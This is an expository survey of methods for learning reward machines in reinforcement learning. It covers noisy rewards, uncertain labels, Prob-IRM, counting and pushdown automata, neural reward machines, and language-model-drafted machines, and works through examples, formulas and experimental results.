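In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (AAAI 2022), Corazza, Gavran and Neider model noisy rewards with a stochastic reward machine, which is a tuple (V, v_I, 2^P, O, δ, σ). It changes state exactly as an ordinary reward machine does, but O is a finite set of probability distributions, and σ: V × 2^P → O assigns one of them to each pair of machine state and label. The agent's reward is drawn at random from that distribution. They consider distributions over bounded intervals. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every interval is a single point.

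In the paper's main example, the agent has to find equipment, then mine gold or platinum, and take the ore to a marketplace without stepping into a trap. Purity and market prices vary, so one ore earns between 0.8 and 1.2 and the other between 0.9 and 1.3, with all values in the range equally likely. (The paper's description makes platinum the more valuable ore, but its worked example gives platinum the lower reward.)

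The learner only needs to find the average rewards, not recover these distributions. Two stochastic reward machines are equivalent in expectation if they give the same average reward at each step of every label sequence, and Corazza and colleagues prove that such machines have the same optimal policy. The learner has to know a bound ε_c on the noise, for example from a sensor's specification. In the mining task, ε_c is 0.2. A trace fits a machine if every observed reward is within ε_c of the machine's average for that step.

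The inference adapts JIRP's formula. In place of the true-or-false variables for the outputs, it has a number o(p, ℓ) for the average reward on label ℓ in state p. For every prefix λℓ whose last observed reward is r, the formula requires

x(λ, p) → |o(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε_c.

The solver must now handle arithmetic as well as logic, but the search still starts with one state and adds more only when necessary. With ε_c = 0.05, the two corridor traces with rewards of 1 and 0.98 no longer conflict, because any average from 0.95 to 1.03 fits both.

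The full algorithm, stochastic reward machine inference (SRMI), first tries to repair a refuted machine by shifting its outputs, as described earlier. It also keeps every trace, not only the counterexamples, and uses them to re-estimate the average rewards after each change. Its estimate is the midpoint between the smallest and largest reward observed for a machine state and label. An ordinary mean could be further from some observed rewards than the noise bound allows. For example, if the bound is 0.05, nine rewards of 0.95 and one of 1.05 have a mean of 0.96, which is 0.09 below the largest. The midpoint is 1, which is within 0.05 of them all. If the noise is not symmetric, the midpoint is a wrong estimate of the mean, so a variant of SRMI keeps a second copy of the machine that uses ordinary means and learns the policy from that copy.

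Corazza and colleagues prove that SRMI converges to a machine equivalent in expectation to the true one, and so to an optimal policy. Like JIRP's theorem, this result requires random exploration and very long episodes. The proof avoids the gap in JIRP's proof because it counts only the ways to connect the states, of which there are finitely many.

The theorem also requires two reward distributions to have the same average if they both fit within one interval of width 2ε_c. Rewards spread evenly over [0.1, 0.2] and over [0, 1] violate this condition, because the wider range contains the narrower one but their averages are 0.5 and 0.15.

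The mining task meets the condition because the two ranges together span 0.5 and 2ε_c is 0.4. But the learner can distinguish the ores only after it has observed two rewards that differ by more than 0.4. One delivery of each ore has about a 3% chance of producing such a pair. Until the learner observes one, a smaller machine with a single state for "has ore" fits the traces.

Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and with a simpler baseline, running each ten times on two tasks. The baseline repeats every counterexample's trajectory several times, averages the rewards and passes the averages to JIRP's inference. In the mining task, the baseline used 20 repeats per counterexample and converged more slowly than SRMI. JIRP timed out because it kept trying larger machines.

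The second task is a farming cycle in which the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order, and the average reward depends on whether conditions are good, medium or bad at the harvest. Each label is the whole environment transition, so the agent rarely sees the same trajectory twice. The baseline needed only five repeats per counterexample but got stuck trying to collect them. SRMI learned an optimal policy, and JIRP timed out again. When the researchers removed the noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks, so SRMI's tolerance for noise did not visibly hurt its performance. They did not test unbounded noise, such as normally distributed errors, which the method's assumptions exclude.

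### An agent that is unsure of its labels

A noisy reward affects one step, but a wrong label can put the machine into the wrong state and make every later prediction wrong. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) adapts JIRP to an agent that does not know which events hold in which cells. The agent keeps a probability that each event holds in each cell, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever its sensor reports on that cell. If the sensor is right 80% of the time and the probability starts at 0.5, one detection raises it to 0.8 and a second to 0.94. The agent includes an event in a cell's label if its probability there is at least 0.5.

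The paper's example is a workspace with two rows of five cells. The agent starts at the left end of the top row, and the coffee machine is in the next cell. The office is the fourth cell of the bottom row. Because of sensor errors, the agent wrongly places an obstacle at the coffee machine and a second office directly above the real one. It walks along the top row, steps down into the real office and earns a reward of 1. Its labels are ∅, {coffee, obstacle}, ∅, {office}, {office}. The true machine enters its failure state on the second label, so it predicts no reward.

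Verginis and colleagues point out that no other machine can encode the rewards under this labelling either. For example, if the agent can stay where it is, it could spend the last step in the cell above the office and get the same labels without the reward.

A search for a consistent machine may therefore never end while the labelling is wrong, which is the reason for the cap on the number of states. Old labels also become unreliable when the agent's beliefs improve. According to Parac and colleagues, the algorithm keeps two estimates of the labelling function, one for generating learning examples and one that is the best so far, and restarts learning when the two differ significantly.

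Verginis and colleagues prove that their algorithm eventually infers an equivalent machine and learns a policy that accomplishes the task. They assume that episodes are long enough and that, from some point on, the estimated events match the true ones with probability above 0.5. In their experiments, the algorithm converged better than a version that never updated its beliefs, ordinary Q-learning, and DDQN. The agent has to gather several readings of the same cell, so the method suits a finite map whose events stay in place. Parac and colleagues note that this requirement makes the method hard to use with continuous states.

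### Prob-IRM: inference that may leave traces unexplained

Parac and colleagues keep the sensor model fixed and change the inference. Their algorithm, Prob-IRM, extends ISA, which learns automata from successful, failed and unfinished episodes. Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended, perhaps because a supervisor reports it. The reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise.

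Prob-IRM converts each sensor reading into a probability that the event really occurred. This depends on how rare the event is. Two of the office grid's 108 cells have coffee machines. If the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time both when there is coffee and when there isn't, the probability of coffee after a detection is

0.99 · 2 / (0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 106) ≈ 0.65.

So about a third of the detections are false alarms, although the sensor is 99% accurate. There is only one office, so a detection from an equally accurate office sensor has a 0.48 probability of being correct. A rule that accepted only detections with a probability above 0.5 would discard every detection of the office.

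Prob-IRM avoids such a cut-off by sampling. From each recorded episode, it draws ten possible traces, making each event true or false at random according to its probability. It then drops empty or repeated labels. If coffee has a probability of 0.8 and the office has a probability of 1, about eight of the ten sampled traces from a delivery are "coffee, office" and two are "office".

Samples like these contradict one another, so Prob-IRM gives each a penalty instead of requiring the machine to fit them all. ILASP, the logic-based learner that ISA uses, then minimises the length of the machine's rules plus the penalties of the samples the machine fails to explain. For example, suppose that of 100 samples from successful episodes, 80 are "coffee, office" and 20 are "office", while all 100 samples from unfinished episodes are "office". The machine "coffee, then office" fails to explain the 20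 successful samples without coffee, and the machine "office" fails to explain the 100 unfinished ones. If the penalties are equal and the rules are similar in length, ILASP returns the first machine. A learner that required an exact fit would find no machine, because the sample "office" appears in both successful and unfinished episodes.

The penalty grows with the number of identical samples and shrinks with the number of samples of the same kind. Without the second adjustment, the many failures of an untrained agent would outweigh its few successes, and the first machines would describe only what to avoid.

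A learner that tolerates errors can treat valid but rare traces as noise. As a trained agent keeps to its best routes, the evidence for other parts of the machine counts for less. Prob-IRM therefore adds examples derived from its current machine. It lists the machine's paths to success and failure and takes every subsequence of their edges. From the path "coffee, office", it gets one success, "coffee, office", and two unfinished traces, "coffee" and "office". These examples count a quarter as much as the sampled ones.

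Prob-IRM also doesn't search for the machine with the fewest states. If ILASP started with a very small machine, it could always ignore the samples that didn't fit, and the search would stop too early. In the experiments, ILASP could use up to ten states from the start, and only the penalty on longer rules discouraged it from using all ten.

### Acting on a belief about the machine state

If the labels are uncertain, so is the machine state. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each state, and updates it after every step:

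b′(v′) = Σ_v Σ_ℓ P(ℓ) · b(v) · [δ(v, ℓ) = v′].

Here P(ℓ) is the probability of label ℓ, and the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If an agent is almost sure it has no coffee and the 99% accurate coffee sensor then reports a detection, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.35 to "no coffee yet" and 0.65 to "has coffee". A neural network takes this belief and the environment state as input and chooses the action. Parac and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

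The agent also gets small rewards for probable progress, a technique called reward shaping. Each machine state v has a potential Φ(v), equal to the number of machine states minus the length of the shortest path from v to success. The extra reward for a step is γ times the expected potential after it, minus the expected potential before it. Suppose the agent must get coffee and then reach the office, and the machine has four states: "no coffee yet", "has coffee", success and failure. "No coffee yet" has a potential of 2 and "has coffee" a potential of 3. After the detection above, the expected potential is 2.65, so with γ = 0.9 the agent receives 0.9 · 2.65 − 2, or about 0.39. Rewards of this form do not change which policies are optimal, and they made learning faster in the coffee task.

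A single noisy trace cannot refute the current machine, so Prob-IRM also uses the belief to decide when to infer a new one. At the end of each episode, it computes an error, the −log of the probability that the belief assigned to the actual outcome. If the agent succeeded, the error is 0.22 when the belief in success was 0.8 and 2.3 when it was 0.1. When the average error since the last inference exceeds 0.6, Prob-IRM runs ILASP again and adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the current one.

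### Results by noise level

Parac and colleagues tested three office tasks and three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent moves continuously among twelve drifting balls and must touch those of certain colours. They set the probability that a detection is correct to 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except that both the coffee and mail sensors were noisy when either event could come first.

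The experiments compared Prob-IRM with ISA, which assumes the labels are correct, and with Recurrent PPO, which uses a recurrent neural network as memory instead of a reward machine. An agent with a handwritten reward machine and the same kind of belief was intended as the upper limit on performance.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | Solved at all levels | Never reliable | Good without noise, much worse with it |
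| Coffee and mail to the office | Solved at all levels | Failed | Good without noise, even worse with it than on the coffee task |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Failed | Good without noise, failed with it |
| Red, green, blue in order | Solved at all levels | Much slower | Good without noise, much worse with it |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Solved at all levels | Slower, but solved | Worse with noise |
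| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solved at all levels | No progress | Failed even without noise |

Prob-IRM usually ended up about as good as the agent with the handwritten machine. In the office tasks it took longer, because it had to learn the machine first. The table supports the main claim that inference under noise has to allow for errors, but ISA failed in the last row for a different reason, which is that the training setup gave it many counterexamples at once and its inference timed out.

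When every detection was only 80% certain, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to do worse at four and did much worse at five. If all five detections have a probability of 0.8, only 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the samples from a perfect run contain all five events. The share of running time spent on inference also rose, from less than 1% in the two delivery tasks to an average of 27% when the agent had to visit four places at the 80% level, and 75% in the worst run.

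In a more realistic test, Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the events, and the classifiers recognised some events much better than others. In the coffee task, Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the agent with the handwritten machine, and neither reached the best possible performance.

### What can still go wrong

Prob-IRM treats repeated readings in the same place as independent evidence. If the agent stays at the coffee machine after the detection described above and gets the same reading twice more, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

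Prob-IRM also has no proof of convergence. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which visiting either A or B is enough. The learner picks the machine with the lowest score, where each edge adds 6 and each sample the machine fails to explain adds a penalty. The penalties of all samples add up to 10. After one visit to A and two to B, the penalties are about 3 for A and 7 for B. A machine with only the edge for B scores 6 + 3 = 9, whereas the correct machine, with both edges, scores 12. After two more visits to A, the machine with only the edge for A has the lowest score, and the learner can keep switching between these two incorrect machines forever. Each switch takes more episodes than the last, about 500 million for the hundredth, so Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice.

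Even without noise, a learned reward machine can omit part of the task. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, a reward machine that tracks only the office explains every trace, so both Prob-IRM and methods that look for the smallest reward machine leave the coffee out. Parac and colleagues remark that sensor errors may help here, because they break the strict link between the two events.

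### Reading a machine learned from noisy data

Noise can add a state that looks like a real stage of the task. In the three-state corridor machine, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 after one empty label and 0.98 after two. The difference comes from a single noisy reward, but the graph doesn't show that. Because penalties for lateness are common, someone who didn't know the task could reasonably conclude that late deliveries lose 2% of their reward.

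Methods that tolerate noise can make the opposite mistake of leaving out real structure. The mining machine may have one state for both ores until the agent happens to see extreme prices, and a machine with only the edge for A doesn't show that B is just as good. Parac and colleagues also found that when they reduced the total penalty from 3,200 to 100 or 200, ILASP returned machines too simple to solve the coffee and mail task reliably. An edge may therefore be missing only because the evidence for it was too weak to justify a longer description.

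A learned machine can be adapted to the sensors as well as the task. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy in the coffee task, Prob-IRM outperformed the agent with the handwritten machine. The handwritten machine has an edge straight from the start to success, for the case where the coffee machine and office are in the same place. Both sensors have a small chance of being wrong together at every step, so the agent's belief in success grows during the episode and can end it too early. This belief grows more slowly in the learned machine. A developer comparing the two graphs might call the difference a mistake, even though it made the agent more successful.

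Repeating the inference with different noise bounds is one way to check a suspicious state. If SRMI's inference used the three corridor traces, the third state would disappear once ε_c reached 0.01, because an average of 0.99 fits rewards of both 1 and 0.98. The second state would remain until ε_c reached 0.5, when an average of 0.5 would fit rewards of both 0 and 1.

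## Tasks with more states, more events or no given labels

The corridor machine has three states, and an agent can earn its first reward there within a few random steps. On larger tasks, methods such as JIRP run into four problems. The number of possible machines grows very quickly, the first reward may take too long to arrive, some tasks need more memory than any finite machine has, and often nobody can supply the labelling function.

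### How fast the search grows

Finding a smallest machine is NP-complete, but that result gives no sense of how much harder the search becomes with one more state or event. Ardon and colleagues give a formula for ISA, the logic-based learner of subgoal automata, which builds edges by choosing from a list of permitted rules. If U is the set of machine states, P the set of events and k the largest number of edges from one state to another, the list contains

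(|U| − 2)(|U| − 1) · k · 2|P|

conditions. An edge can start in any state except the accepting and rejecting ones, and it can end in any other state. That gives the first two factors. The last factor is there because an edge can require each event to be present or absent.

With four states, eight events and k = 1, the list has 2 · 3 · 1 · 16 = 96 conditions. (Six more rules create the edges, for a total of 102 permitted rules in the office grid.) With eight states, 20 events and k = 2, the list has 6 · 7 · 2 · 40 = 3,360 conditions, which is 35 times as many. The learner has to pick a subset of the list, and the number of subsets rises from about 10²⁹ to about 10¹⁰¹¹. Most of these subsets break some constraint, and the solver doesn't try them one at a time. Still, doubling the number of events doubles the list, and doubling the number of states makes it at least four times as long.

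### Conditions about groups of objects

Many of those states exist only because ordinary events have no internal structure. An ordinary learner treats "at checkpoint 0" and "at checkpoint 1" as unrelated, even if both checkpoints are yellow. A first-order reward machine, or FORM, can also use the conditions "some yellow checkpoint" and "all yellow checkpoints". The "some" condition replaces several parallel edges with one, and the "all" condition removes the need for a separate state for each subset of checkpoints.

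These extra conditions make the list longer for a given number of states. With C colours, each edge can use 2|P| + 4C conditions instead of 2|P|, because "some" and "all" can each be required or forbidden for each colour. First-order machines are easier to find only when they need fewer states or edges. The table applies both formulas to a grid with a goal and checkpoints in six colours. Each colour has two checkpoints, except in tasks with more yellow ones. Every machine includes a rejecting state.

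| Task | Ordinary machine: states | Conditions to choose from | First-order machine: states | Conditions to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 6 | 520 | 4 | 300 |
| 4 yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 18 | 8,160 | 4 | 324 |
| 6 yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 66 | 141,440 | 4 | 348 |
| Any blue, both yellow, number 7, then the goal | 8 | 2,184 | 6 | 1,000 |

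The last row shows the hardest task, on which the ordinary learner timed out. Both learners succeeded on the task in the first row. The first-order learner had the correct machine by the third round of training and the ordinary learner by the fourth. The agent with the first-order machine then learned faster because it had fewer policies to train. On the task with green checkpoints and lava, where both machines have the same number of states, the two agents did about equally well.

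So the benefit depends on whether the task refers to groups. The method also needs memory that the drawing of the machine doesn't show. To evaluate "all yellow checkpoints", it records what the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state. The policy for that state receives one extra bit per yellow checkpoint, so six checkpoints produce 64 possible combinations. This moves the memory from the machine to the policy, where a neural network may be able to generalise across the combinations.

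The result is easier to read than an ordinary machine, provided the reader knows that the record is emptied whenever the state changes. So in the last task in the table, if the agent passes a yellow checkpoint on its way to the blue one, it has to visit the yellow one again.

Hierarchies of reward machines, which Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues proposed in 2023, also reduce the size, by having small machines call each other as subroutines. For a task that repeats the same five-step errand ten times, a flat machine needs 51 states. A hierarchy needs an 11-state machine for the repetitions and a six-state machine for the errand. If each machine also has a rejecting state, the product of the first two factors in the formula is 2,550 for the flat machine and 110 + 30 = 140 for the hierarchy.

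Ardon and colleagues object that the learner must be told each machine's level in the hierarchy and learns the machines from the bottom up, so someone has to know roughly how the task divides. They also object that calls don't help with "all yellow checkpoints", because the agent can still visit the checkpoints in any order. A hierarchy of small graphs should be easier to read than one large graph, at least if each small machine corresponds to a recognisable subtask.

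### Waiting for the first reward

A better search for machines doesn't help until the agent has received a nonzero reward. As in the corridor, JIRP can start with the machine that always outputs 0, and the agent then moves at random until it happens to complete the task.

How long this lasts depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a grid has eight marked places, the task is to visit n of them in a fixed order, and a random agent is equally likely to visit any of the eight next. If a wrong visit ends the episode, the agent succeeds with probability (1/8)ⁿ. If wrong visits are harmless, the agent needs eight visits on average to reach each correct place, and it fails only if the episode ends before it finishes.

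| Stages | Chance of success if a wrong visit ends the attempt | Chance of success if wrong visits are harmless and an episode has 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 64 | about 3 in 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | about 1 in 4 |
| 6 | 1 in 262,144 | about 1 in 32 |
| 8 | 1 in 17 million | about 1 in 540 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.1 billion | about 1 in 19,000 |

Longer episodes almost remove the problem in the last column, because an agent that made 200 visits would nearly always complete ten stages. This may be why JIRP coped with office tasks of up to four stages, where episodes had 1,000 steps and wrong visits did no damage. A real random walk does worse than this model predicts, since it tends to stay near its starting point and rarely reaches distant places.

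Small penalties can make the wait much longer. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained neural networks to find an invisible path across a grid, where every step off the path sent the agent back to the start. Without a penalty, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. With a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, all five fell to 0%, although the penalty didn't change the best policy, which never steps off the path.

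These agents had no learned reward machine, but JIRP could plausibly get stuck in the same way. The first penalty would rule out the machine that always outputs 0. The next machine could predict the penalties perfectly but contain no positive reward, and an agent that followed it would explore even less.

A common remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for observations the agent has not seen before. In the penalised task, two such bonuses brought the success rate back up to between 13% and 59%. How much they helped depended on the network's memory. In the version without penalties, one bonus raised the best network's success rate from 17% to 63%, but a network without memory dropped from 6% to 0%. A bonus may also fail to help JIRP, whose agent has no memory while its machine has only one state. However, JIRP needs only one lucky episode to get its first counterexample, whereas Malegaonkar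 and colleagues measured how reliably the trained policy succeeded.

DeepSynth avoids the wait by inferring an automaton from the order in which the agent meets objects. Creus Castanver and colleagues instead start with a machine that rewards intermediate stages. They have a large pretrained model draft the machine, and they add its rewards to those of the environment. They tested this on three grid tasks with long chains of stages. In one, the agent has to find the key to a door, behind which is the key to a second door.

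Their agent earned near-perfect rewards on all three tasks. A deep Q-network made no progress, with or without a curiosity bonus, and neither did ReAct, in which a language model writes out its reasoning and picks the actions itself. The training curves show why the draft helps. The agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards for keys and doors, and only then started to complete the whole task.

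The same approach worked in Craftium, a three-dimensional environment modelled on Minecraft, where the world is different in every episode. The agent must gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond, and it is rewarded only for the diamond. The agent learned the full sequence with the drafted machine, while the same algorithm without it made very little progress.

Extra rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the same if no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect without finishing. With discounting, those conditions are not enough. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and worth 1, and the machine also gives 0.1 for picking up a useless key three steps in the opposite direction. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal has a return of about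 0.91, and fetching the key first has a return of about 0.96. The agent would therefore fetch the key first, although going straight to the goal is best in the original task.

A person could spot the useless key in the graph. But a pretrained model wrote the machine, and these agents did not infer it from experience. The graph therefore shows the model's version of the task, and the environment's own reward might follow a different rule.

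### Tasks that need counting or retracing

Some tasks cannot be represented by any reward machine, however large. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes one on a grid with lettered cells, where the agent must make N visits to A, then one to B, then N to C. N varies from episode to episode and has no upper limit.

A reward machine with K states has too few states to give each number of visits to A from 1 to K + 1 its own state, so two of these numbers must lead to the same one. If they are three and five, for example, the same later events earn the same reward in both cases. The machine therefore gives the same reward for "three As, B, three Cs" as for "five As, B, three Cs", although only the first should earn any.

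Episodes end in practice, so N has a limit and a finite machine exists. If N is at most 10, the machine needs 22 states: 11 for the number of As so far, 10 for the number of Cs still to come, and one for when the attempt is over. If N is at most 100, it needs 202. JIRP could in principle learn these machines from long enough episodes, but each new value of N would add states, and a reader would have to notice that the long chain represents a count.

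A counting reward automaton adds counters to the machine. Each edge specifies a condition on the label, whether each counter must be zero, how much to add to or subtract from each counter, and the reward. The task with A, B and C needs one counter and two states besides the final one:

| Visit | Machine state afterwards | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | u₀ | 1 |
| A | u₀ | 2 |
| B | u₁ | 2 |
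| C | u₁ | 1 |
| C | u₁ | 0 |

Once the counter reaches zero in u₁, the automaton moves to its final state and gives a reward of 1. A person can read the rule from this small graph. But the policy doesn't become smaller, because the agent's decisions depend on the counter as well as the state. With N up to 100, two states and 101 counter values make 202 combinations, which is also the number of states in the finite machine.

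An automaton with two counters can simulate any computer program, as Bester and colleagues note. No algorithm can therefore decide in every case whether such an automaton will ever give a reward, because that algorithm could also decide whether any program ever stops, which is impossible. The exhaustive checks used for finite machines would still work for episodes of limited length, but not in general.

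Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more modest extension that gives the machine a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added symbol is accessible. In their example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return along the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way back, the agent must reverse the move on top of the stack, and the machine then removes that move. If the agent went up, up and right to the treasure, it must return left, down and down.

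A finite machine would need to store the whole route, and there are more than a million sequences of ten moves in four directions. Counters can also store it, but the number of combinations they need grows exponentially with the route's length.

A policy that depended on the entire stack would have the same trouble, since a stack of up to ten moves has about 1.4 million possible contents. Varricchione and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on only the top k symbols. In the maze k = 1 is enough, which leaves five possibilities (the four moves and an empty stack). Their test for whether k symbols suffice is stricter than necessary, because it requires situations with the same top symbols to have the same value as well as the same best actions. The maze can fail this test because a longer route takes longer to retrace, even though the next move back depends only on the top symbol.

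In both papers, the machine is given and the agent learns only the policy. Bester and colleagues report that a language model can write the counting automaton from a description of the task. If the agent instead had to infer the machine from traces and had only seen values of N up to 3, a finite chain and a machine with a counter would both fit every trace but give different results for N = 4. A learner that minimised the number of states would always favour the counter, so it would need some way to decide when a counter is worth adding.

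### Learning the events together with the machine

So far somebody has always supplied a labelling function. The method in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) doesn't need one, because it learns the events and the machine together from observations and rewards.

A neural network takes the current observation, such as an image, and outputs a probability for each of a fixed number of symbols. The symbols serve as labels but have no meaning at the start. A table T contains the probability of moving from each machine state v to each state v′ given each symbol ℓ. The method keeps a belief over machine states and updates it as Prob-IRM does, but uses the learned probabilities in T instead of fixed transitions.

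A second table gives the probability of each reward in each state. The whole calculation is smooth, so an optimiser can adjust the network and both tables at once to make the predicted rewards match the observed ones. The policy, another neural network, receives the observation and the belief.

A temperature τ between 0 and 1 controls how close the probabilities in the tables are to 0 or 1. The method divides the raw scores by τ before converting them into probabilities. Scores of 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 when τ is 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 when τ is 0.1. At low temperatures the model is almost an ordinary deterministic machine.

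Dewidar and Umili tested the method on a grid with several items, where the agent observed either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. The agent had to visit items in any order or in a set order, in some cases while avoiding others. Over five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward than an agent with a recurrent network. The gap was widest in tasks with items to avoid, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the frequent and clear negative rewards. This is consistent with the problem of the first reward, since the method can't learn the symbols or the machine while every reward is 0.

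The experiments fixed the number of symbols at five, the true number, so the method was still given some information about the task. They allowed five or 30 machine states, and the rewards were almost the same in both cases.

Dewidar and Umili call their approach "far more explainable" than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact. Their results are training rewards, which don't measure explainability. T has 125 entries with five states and 4,500 with 30. A person could probably draw the five-state machine if most of its entries were close to 0 or 1.

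Even a clean graph would have edges marked "symbol 3", and the reader would have to work out what that symbol means. It may not match any single event. If tea and coffee have the same effect on the reward, the network doesn't need different symbols for them.

### Drafts that the learner can overrule

Foundation models, large pretrained models of language or images, can propose a machine with readable names before the agent has any experience. JIRP-style inference can then correct the proposal. The algorithm of Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prompts the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as an expert. For example, as an expert on American traffic rules, it lists the steps for turning right at a junction. Further prompts map these steps to events and actions and turn them into an automaton.

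The automaton separates label sequences that might end in a positive reward from those that can't, without specifying the rewards themselves. The learner then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits its counterexamples and gives no positive reward to a sequence that the automaton rejects. If the agent earns a positive reward on a rejected sequence, the automaton must be wrong, so the algorithm adds that sequence to the prompt and requests a new automaton. It stops querying after a fixed number of queries so that wrong answers can't cause an endless loop.

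Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that learning converged 30% faster in two case studies. However, the check works in only one direction. It never refutes a draft that accepts too many sequences, and such a draft just fails to narrow the search. A draft used this way also doesn't help the agent find its first reward, because the smallest candidate, the machine that always outputs 0, never gives a positive reward and is therefore compatible with every draft.

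The final machine is as readable as JIRP's, and it has been tested against rewards from the environment, unlike machines that go straight from the language model into training.

Creus Castanver and colleagues list the corrections that people made to their drafts. GPT-4o wrote the drafts for all but one set of tasks. Four of the seven groups of environments, including the diamond task, needed no corrections. In another, the draft overlooked that an agent can drop a key after picking it up. In the corridor task with a hidden key, the draft had too few intermediate rewards, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. For a simulated robot arm, the drafted rewards led the arm to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled them. The dropped-key error is visible in the graph as a missing edge, but the robot-arm error is much harder to see because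 it affected only the reward values and not the events.

The exception was a set of 1,000 generated grid tasks, for which various open language models wrote the machines, the labelling code and the instructions. Larger models were correct more often, and some models were better at writing the machines than the code. Another language model judged correctness, and it came from the same family as some of the models it assessed, so these results are weaker evidence than a comparison with machines known to be correct.

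### Labels from images

*RM-VLM* provides that comparison. It uses one model, Gemma-4-31B, both to write the machines and to label images. Its 12 tasks span three simulated settings: a grid of coloured shapes, a room seen in first person where the agent picks up balls and boxes, and a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube.

The model wrote the events and a machine for each task ten times. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine accepted the same shortest label sequences as an expert's, up to a length of 15. The other six machines were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as having two edges from a state that applied to the same label. Small machines are easier for a language model to write, much as they are easier for a learner to find. When the experts supplied the events and the model wrote a separate small machine for each independent part of the task, which a program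 then combined, all 120 machines were right. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, 87 of 120 were right, and it failed every time on three of the four robot tasks, in which the robot can do things in several orders.

Labelling is the weaker part. The table gives the model's accuracy in determining whether an event was true in an image.

| Setting or event | Correct labels |
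|---|---|
| Grid of shapes, all events | 99.6% |
| Robot arm, all events | 85.7% |
| Robot arm: cube in the drawer | 99.3% |
| Robot arm: drawer open | 74.6% |
| Robot arm: window fully open | 59.0% |

The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time. The "window open" detector was right less often than that, but a reader who saw its name on an edge would have no reason to suspect it.

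Small error rates matter too. When the researchers flipped 2% of the labels at random in a grid task with six objects, an agent that treated every label as correct was in the wrong machine state at some point in 46% of episodes and completed the task in 55%.

To reduce the effect of wrong labels, *RM-VLM* keeps a belief over machine states, as Prob-IRM does, and adds knowledge about which labels are possible. Every object on the grid has a colour and a shape, so if the model outputs "red" but no shape, the label is probably wrong. In the paper's example, the task is to reach a red object. If the model outputs only "red", the belief that the agent has not yet reached one stays at 0.94. If it outputs "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the agent has succeeded rises to 0.84. For the robot, the machine also includes the rule that a locked drawer can't be open. Using this belief raised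 success in the grid task with 2% wrong labels from 55% to 79%.

After training on recorded episodes, agents succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts on the grid, 56% to 93% in the room and 53% to 98% with the robot arm. Agents whose reward came from asking the model to judge the whole task did worse on all 12 tasks. The lowest robot score, 53%, was for closing and locking the drawer and the window. True labels would have raised it to 97%. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on this task with the same imperfect labels, but did worse on the two tasks with the cube.

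The agents used machines and lists of possible labels written by experts, so these success rates don't measure the whole pipeline. The method also needs some correctly labelled episodes to estimate how often the model is wrong about each event.

The robot scenes are the most realistic of these settings, with continuous movements and camera-like images, but they are simulated. The machine is easy to read in these scenes because its events come from an English sentence. A reader can check whether the machine matches that sentence, but would need the environment's own rewards to check whether the sentence describes the task correctly.
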